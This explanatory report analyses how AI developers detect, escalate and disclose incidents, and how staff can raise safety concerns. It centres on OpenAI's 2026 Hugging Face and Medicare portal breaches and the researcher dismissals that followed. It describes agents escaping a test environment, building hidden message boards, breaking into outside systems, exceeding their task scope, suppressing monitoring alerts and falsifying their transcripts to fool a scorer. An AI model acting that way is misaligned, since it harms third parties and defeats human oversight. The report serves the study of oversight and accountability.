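California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", with safeguards removed, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta blames a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development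 over safety and accountability".

OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would suggest very poor control, while 80 in ten million might suggest that the company carefully records small problems.

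OpenAI rejects the state's account. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the company told CNBC the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI said it had responded to the Hugging Face attack by publishing a technical report, commissioning and publishing an independent one, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe.

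The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give several briefings and still hand over few documents.

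The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. If staff saw the signs and carried on, this would support Bonta's claim about the company's culture. If nobody noticed them, OpenAI's monitoring was poor, perhaps because it had spent too little on it, but its reassuring statements could have been sincere.

The advocacy groups' suit against five developers gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out. This is a weak defence, since OpenAI could have been careless even if its competitors were too. But if companies with different leaders and cultures also have such incidents, shared incentives or technical difficulties become more likely causes, whereas OpenAI's culture would be the obvious explanation if only OpenAI had them.

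California is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. These are more serious threats than the penalty it also seeks, which is $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count many more violations, though, for example by counting each customer whom a statement misled.

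The suit also shows how a company's candour can be used against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Companies should face consequences for unsafe testing, but a competitor's lawyers might conclude from this that publishing less is safer.

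### Candour and the claim that companies exaggerate

OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the view that companies hide their dangers. The company published a long account of an embarrassing failure and called the failure a "warning shot". In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some training, and in September it paused more. ITPro reports that OpenAI then decided not to release its next Astra model because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

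OpenAI could hardly have hidden the July attack, so it had some reason to publish its own account first. The decision on the Astra model is stronger evidence of good faith, because the company acted on the results of its own tests and gave up revenue. Even so, regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI unusually closely by then, and it might behave differently under less scrutiny. The pauses also count against the idea that no company can slow down alone, which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested before the pauses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

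Some critics go further and say that AI companies exaggerate danger. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fears about AI to lobby for rules that would favour them. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025. Neither was neutral, since Meta competed with these companies and Sacks opposed much of the regulation that Anthropic supported.

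The argument that companies overstate risk is plausible but incomplete. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos system could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities was both a warning and an advertisement. Expensive safety rules can hurt a small competitor more than a company that already has a large compliance department.

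Companies can exaggerate one kind of danger and understate another. Northmere may benefit from announcing that its next model could transform cyber warfare, but it gains nothing by admitting that nobody reads its logs. If incentives shape what companies say about risk, we should expect them to talk freely about dangers that make their technology look impressive, and much less about failures that make their management look bad.

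California accuses OpenAI of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while repeatedly assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. Bonta also objects to "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" because he thinks the attack was a foreseeable result of poor testing. If he is right, a story about an uncontrollable machine could draw attention away from the managers who approved the test.

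### What evidence would separate the accounts

The best evidence of whether a company is candid about risk would be a comparison between what it knew on a given date and what it told the public then. If its internal estimates of a risk were regularly higher than its published ones, it was understating the risk, and if they were regularly lower, it was exaggerating, as some critics complain. Published incidents can't settle the question, because outsiders can't count the unpublished ones.

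The 80 incidents allow a small version of this test. Someone with OpenAI's full list could check how many cases the company had already made public, how soon it did so, and whether it left out the worst ones. A company would look honest if it published its serious cases promptly and omitted trivial ones, but not if it published mainly cases that victims or journalists had already discovered.

Auditors could also check whether later corrections to a company's risk estimates mostly raise or lower them. Honest mistakes should make the estimates too high about as often as too low, so if nearly every correction raised the estimate, that would suggest a bias. It wouldn't prove one, because researchers often find new abilities in a model months after its release, and these can also raise the estimate.

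Decisions that nobody outside the company knew about would reveal more than public ones. An auditor could look for cases where a private test gave a bad result shortly before a planned release, then check whether the company delayed the release, changed the safeguards, or changed the test. The order of events matters because a company that lowers its requirements after seeing a bad result is behaving very differently from one that had already planned the change.

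Some of this evidence could come out in court. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a "fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Even a full trial would cover only one company, and mostly tests that had gone wrong, whereas an auditor could also examine the ones that went well.

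## How dangerous behaviour is detected and reported upwards

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. It can fail even when nobody tries to hide anything, and an engineer can know about a danger for weeks before anyone with that authority finds out. Dated records from two OpenAI incidents in the summer of 2026 show roughly where the warnings stalled.

### The escalation chain

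A company that handles a warning well takes it through seven steps. Computer security teams follow much the same sequence when a human attacker breaks in.

| Step | Typical failure | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or a person records a signal | Nobody monitors that system, or an agent alters the log | A time-stamped log, stored where agents can't change it |
| Someone reviews the signal | The alert joins a queue that nobody reads | The reviewer's name, the time and what they looked at |
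| The reviewer grades its severity | The reviewer treats it as normal for this kind of test | The grade, the written rule behind it and the reasons |
| A named person takes charge | Each team assumes that another team has it | The owner's name and every handover |
| A decision-maker stops the system or lets it run | The person who sees the danger lacks the authority, or can't find every running copy | The decision and the reasons, including for a decision to carry on |
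| The company tells affected outsiders | The company waits until it has the full story | The message, the recipient, the time and the reply |
| Someone checks later that the lesson held | The company repairs one flaw and closes the file | A repeat test, dated after the repair |

If an early step in the chain fails, the later steps are useless. At Northmere, the invented developer, a program logs what the four hundred internal copies do, but nobody reads the log, so the chain ends at the first step. Even an excellent emergency committee would never meet, because no reports would reach it.

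Grading the severity of an incident is harder for AI than for ordinary break-ins. Companies test whether a model can hack by telling it to hack, so routine tests set off security alarms. Reviewers may also grade an incident by the damage so far, which gives a low grade to an escape after which the agent did little. It would be better to grade it by what the agent could have done next.

The person on duty also has more incentive to let a test run than to stop it. The test will probably turn out fine, whereas if they stop it over a false alarm, their colleagues will lose a day's work and know whom to blame. Decisions to carry on often go unrecorded because nothing visibly happens, though an auditor would learn more from them than from most shutdowns.

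### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreed scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the attack, so the dates below for OpenAI's own actions rely largely on OpenAI's own account.

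| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI and Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted a first message to each other on an internal server that supplied them with software | |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet without permission | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
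| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Got online again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
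| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of research models mainly responsible |

Detection worked better than the outcome suggests. OpenAI's people or tools noticed something in May, in June and again on 5 July, all before the agents touched Hugging Face's production systems. After the June alert, responders correctly worked out that agents in a cyber test were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised letting the test run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the staff may have thought that a hacking test ought to produce suspicious network activity.

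On 5 July the evidence was much worse. Responders took the server offline that day after finding that agents had taken it over. They repaired it as one would after a human break-in, by closing the routes the attacker had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. But the agents still had the same tasks, some of them impossible, and still tended to look for ways round them. They were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

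The clearest failure of escalation is in OpenAI's account of those two days in July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But one team had seen such messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June, so the information was inside the company for about six weeks without reaching the people who most needed it.

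Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff saw these warnings among all the other alerts of those weeks, so they were harder to spot then than they are in a short table. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts there were. The number matters because the on-call team made a bad mistake if it handled only five alerts in June, but the grading system was the bigger problem if it handled five thousand.

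Nobody at OpenAI seems to have stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down on 12 July as many agents' runs ended, and they don't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI says it had not yet noticed the attack by then.

Attribution took another week and required evidence from both companies. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. While following it up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server.

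Staff were also slow to stop the agents, and began halting the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research models, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. An order to stop is less effective if nobody has a complete list of what is running.

### Whether the logs can be trusted

An examiner who reconstructs such an incident depends on logs, which these agents had a motive to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check them for cheating. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful forgery would be harder to find.

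Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but can't rule it out. This matters for an audit because logs are weak evidence of what agents did if those agents can access the machine that stores them.

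### OpenAI's new rules

After the attack, OpenAI began writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return. It also expanded automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

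OpenAI says that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but such a detector is easy to build once the company knows what the attack looked like. Detection was also the smaller problem, because OpenAI did get alerts before the attack, and the June one ended with advice to carry on. The rule that staff pause unless they can show that the alarm is false is therefore more valuable than the better alarm, provided that staff follow it even late at night during an important test.

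The last step is to check whether the developer has learned from the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes of an incident, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation of July's attack did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

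### The Medicare portal

In mid-June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After failing to get the data, it broke into an old statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

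This time the first step failed, because no alarm alerted either OpenAI or the Australian government to the Medicare break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing the past activity of models in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Hugging Face attack had prompted that review, so OpenAI might never have found the break-in without this later, more conspicuous incident.

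OpenAI then waited about a month to tell anyone in the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the warning using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in an inbox where the public reports security flaws, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency began work on it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear until nine days after the email arrived, so the government was also slow to escalate the warning.

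According to OpenAI's statement, relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to send agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could have sent a first warning and followed it with the full account, and the delay was risky because the flaw was still there in September and someone with worse intentions could have used it in the meantime. The company knew how to move faster, since in July it had reported the flaw in its own server to the software's maker within a day of finding the takeover, and it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

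White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian members of parliament in October. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access. The quick warning is encouraging, but a single case that occurred while a national government was investigating the company doesn't show that OpenAI routinely gives such warnings.

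### Three measures of delay

An auditor can turn these histories into three numbers:

- Time to detection runs from the start of the behaviour until a person or tool at the company first identifies it.
- Time to escalation runs from detection until someone with the authority to stop the system learns of it.
- Time to notification runs from detection until the company tells the outsiders affected.

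Some people count notification time from the event itself, which gives 84 days for the Medicare delay, based on the dates Australia's prime minister gave, 18 June and 10 September. The break-in happened on 18 June in universal time, but it was already early on 19 June in Australia, where the email arrived on 10 September. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days, with about 54 days to detection and another 29 to notification. A discrepancy of about a day is trivial here, but it would matter a great deal for a 72-hour legal deadline.

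| Measure | Agents' message board, from 12 May | Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Medicare portal, from 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | About 2 weeks | 9 days | 54 days |
| Time to escalation | About 6 weeks or more | A day at most | No date published |
| Time to notification | Doesn't apply | Same day | 29 days |

The first two columns cover parts of the same incident, but one makes the company look very bad and the other makes it look fairly good. A company that wanted to look good would count from 20 July, when it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. An auditor should therefore count from the earliest record of the behaviour and require the company to justify any later date.

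Sometimes there is no public date of detection to start from. In September, after a news report about a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites and used them as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the company didn't say when it had learned of this, and that it blamed the lack of an industry standard for disclosing such behaviour. There is no such standard, but OpenAI could have published the date without one.

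Averages can mislead as well. If staff escalate nine incidents within an hour and the tenth after six weeks, the median is still no more than an hour, yet the tenth may be the most important. Time to detection also leaves out incidents the company never detected. When OpenAI searched its old runs and found the Medicare break-in, the search was sensible but made its average time to detection worse. An auditor who rewarded low averages would discourage companies from searching for incidents they had missed.

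### Threats from users

Companies also have to watch for dangerous users. Someone may tell a chatbot about a plan to attack a school, or ask for help with one. The reporting chain is similar, but the signal is a private conversation, and the company may need to warn an intended victim or the police.

In August 2025, OpenAI described its procedure in *Helping people when they need it most*. Automated tools pick out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others and send them to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

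Two stages are necessary because real threats are rare. Suppose Northmere has ten million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous, so if Northmere sent every flag to the police, most of the people they visited would be harmless, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people who had asked about a film.

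Human reviewers make referrals more accurate, but they still have to trade off missing dangerous users against reporting harmless ones. If they recognise 72 of the 90 dangerous users and wrongly refer 1% of the others, the police receive 172 names, including 100 harmless people. With a stricter rule, the reviewers might refer 30 dangerous users and five harmless ones. Armed officers would visit far fewer innocent people, but the police would not learn of 70 of the 100 dangerous users.

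Privacy matters for safety too, because people tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else. A user with violent thoughts who expects a report to the police may stop talking about them, including to a system that might have suggested getting help. But the person at risk never agreed to Northmere's privacy policy. The case for disclosure is strongest when a conversation names a target and shows both intent and the means to act. Also requiring the threat to be imminent protects many harmless users, but it can miss someone who describes a plan months ahead.

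Banning the account is an unsatisfactory compromise. It stops Northmere's model from helping, but the user can open another account or go to a competitor, and the company can no longer monitor a person it thought dangerous. The file should therefore record both the ban and why the reviewers did or didn't contact the police. An auditor can check that reasoning in files without names, so the audit needn't expose more people's conversations.

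### What a low incident count means

A company that reports few incidents may have safe systems or poor detection, and an outsider can't tell which from the count alone. Suppose Northmere reports two incidents in a year and a competitor reports 40. If Northmere's monitoring catches one incident in 50, it had about 100. If the competitor's catches four in five, it had about 50. The competitor is then safer, assuming the two run a similar number of agents and their incidents are equally serious.

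Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, according to Infobae. This is better evidence that such cases are rare than a mere absence of reports, but its strength depends on whether the search would have recognised such a case. The number of logs reviewed doesn't settle that.

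A company can estimate how many incidents its monitors miss by planting harmless test incidents and counting how many the monitors catch. If Northmere plants 20 and its monitors catch 15, its detection rate is about 75%, so if they catch 30 real incidents, about 40 probably occurred. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted incidents resemble real ones, and testers cannot plant a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of. Before May 2026, few testers would have thought to plant a message board written by agents. Even so, the method gives an auditor something to measure. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes of roughly this kind to test its controls.

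### Near misses and aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, and they happen while there is still time to make changes. OpenAI had several before the Hugging Face incident, including the takeover of its own server on 26 June.

Aviation learned to collect reports of near misses after a crash that followed a similar near miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

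The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

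The same arrangement could help with AI, because different developers' agents misbehave in similar ways. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If OpenAI's team could have filed a confidential report in May, other developers could have searched their own systems for the same behaviour, and someone outside OpenAI might have asked why the tests were still running. Protecting people who file reports also addresses a problem created by California's lawsuit, in which the state is using OpenAI's published admissions against the company.

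There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not disguise which company it is. Pilots also usually report their own mistakes, whereas an AI engineer would often be reporting an employer's secrets. Reports to NASA are voluntary, so they can reveal hazards but not how often they occur. A confidential system for AI would therefore work best alongside mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and a company shouldn't get immunity for an attack on somebody else just because it reported the attack.

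Near misses mostly fall outside the present rules, particularly where the law counts a loss of control only if someone gets hurt. The British government is considering how companies could identify and report them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objects that the plan has no timetable and puts no obligation on developers. She adds that any duty to report might apply only to the victims, such as the operators of essential services. Such a rule would not cover the June takeover of OpenAI's server, which had no outside victim to report it.

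## How staff raise safety concerns

A near miss often harms no one outside the company, so an auditor may only hear of it from staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group, did not mention these warnings.

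That account is third-hand, but it illustrates what staff can add to a company's files. The files show which tests ran, but are less likely to show that someone dropped a test to save a week, or that a manager rejected a warning in conversation. Staff also know which records are misleading. An auditor at Northmere, the invented developer, might find every entry in the monitoring log marked as reviewed, and learn only from an engineer that a script adds the mark at midnight.

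Employees may see only a small part of a decision, so an auditor should treat what they say as a lead and look for a second source.

### Where a report can go

An employee worried about a danger can report it to roughly six places. The last column of this table covers SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which protects only some staff and some kinds of report.

| Route | Who receives the report | Who can retaliate | Can SB 53 protect it? |
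|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A superior, who may have approved the test | The manager, through pay, projects or dismissal | Yes |
| Anonymous channel | Usually legal or compliance staff | Anyone who can guess the author | Yes |
| Board | Directors or a board committee | Executives, who still control the employee's job | Probably |
| Auditor | An outside examiner | The company, if it learns who spoke | No |
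| Regulator | The state attorney general or a federal authority | The company, if it learns who spoke | Yes |
| Press | A journalist, and then everyone | The company, which may also sue over its secrets | No |

Anonymity protects staff less when few people know about the problem they report. If only four people knew that Northmere had switched off a filter, a manager who reads an anonymous report about the filter can narrow the author down to those four.

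A board can overrule the executives, so it is formally the strongest internal route for raising a concern. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter oversees safety practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. But directors get most of their information from executives, who may work out who complained once directors start asking questions. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that HR gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about security. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, reportedly for leaking information.

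### The 2024 exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024 after press coverage. They had been a serious obstacle to outside scrutiny because they gave the company a way to punish former employees, whom it could no longer dismiss.

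In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws covered illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on that committee until September 2024.

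In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI who its reporting channels report to. This matters for any hotline, since an employee gains little if the complaint goes to an ally of the person it concerns. Even a formal inquiry can lack a safe channel. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigation that preceded Altman's return to the board in March 2024.

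### Company policies and the law

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers staff several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its safety framework that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously, and that reports about the official in charge of it would go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. Google and Meta forbid retaliation in general codes of conduct, which also cover matters such as bribery and harassment. Each company decides for itself whether it has retaliated, which weakens all these promises.

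Since January 2026, SB 53 has also given some staff in California a legal right to raise concerns. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

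Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

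The Act leaves large gaps in protection. An infrastructure engineer who notices that agents have taken over a server may not be covered, because assessing risk is not part of the job, and contractors are not covered at all. A report that managers cancelled a test probably wouldn't meet the Act's catastrophic-risk standard. It might still qualify if the company had promised the test in its safety framework, because the Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A vague framework therefore weakens staff protection as well as making the company harder to audit. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

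The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive also protects people who go to the press if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or the danger to the public is imminent. The European AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But reports must concern a breach of law, and an engineer in San Francisco would struggle to challenge a dismissal there under European employment law.

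Neither law lists an outside auditor among the people to whom staff can safely report. However, the Directive lets a company appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble names auditors as one possibility, so a company could give its auditor that role.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category would help staff report risks that no law yet forbids. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

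Even a good law may not help an employee who can't prove why the company dismissed them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

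### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all posted publicly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

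*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led up to this. During the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed plans for models that would reason longer but write down fewer of their steps, which would make them harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist.

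By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If so, he had tried most of the accepted ways to raise a concern before he lost his job.

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as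 the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

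The researchers say that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. They report different spoken ones:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, without telling him what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
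- Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its complaint about Wang hard to identify.

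The three fired researchers said in an open letter that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source for The Information, as did Greenblatt. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* singles out this request as an early test of the company's good faith. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

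Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it named METR one of its four embedded assessors. Greenblatt has since joined METR. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

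Those questions cover most of what has not been publicly established. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for some of its silence, since employers usually keep such matters private and a detailed public account of a leak could repeat the secret. It has much less excuse for not telling the researchers in writing, because they already know whatever they are accused of leaking.

Because the messages were set to disappear, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether a leak took place in those chats. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can use a real breach of its rules to get rid of people it finds troublesome.

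The best available test would be to compare the three researchers with other staff. Their account would become much more plausible if investigators found similar chats on the phones of employees who hadn't criticised OpenAI and who kept their jobs. OpenAI's account would become much more plausible if it had dismissed everyone who broke the same rule. An auditor with access to the disciplinary files could make this comparison without publishing anyone's name.

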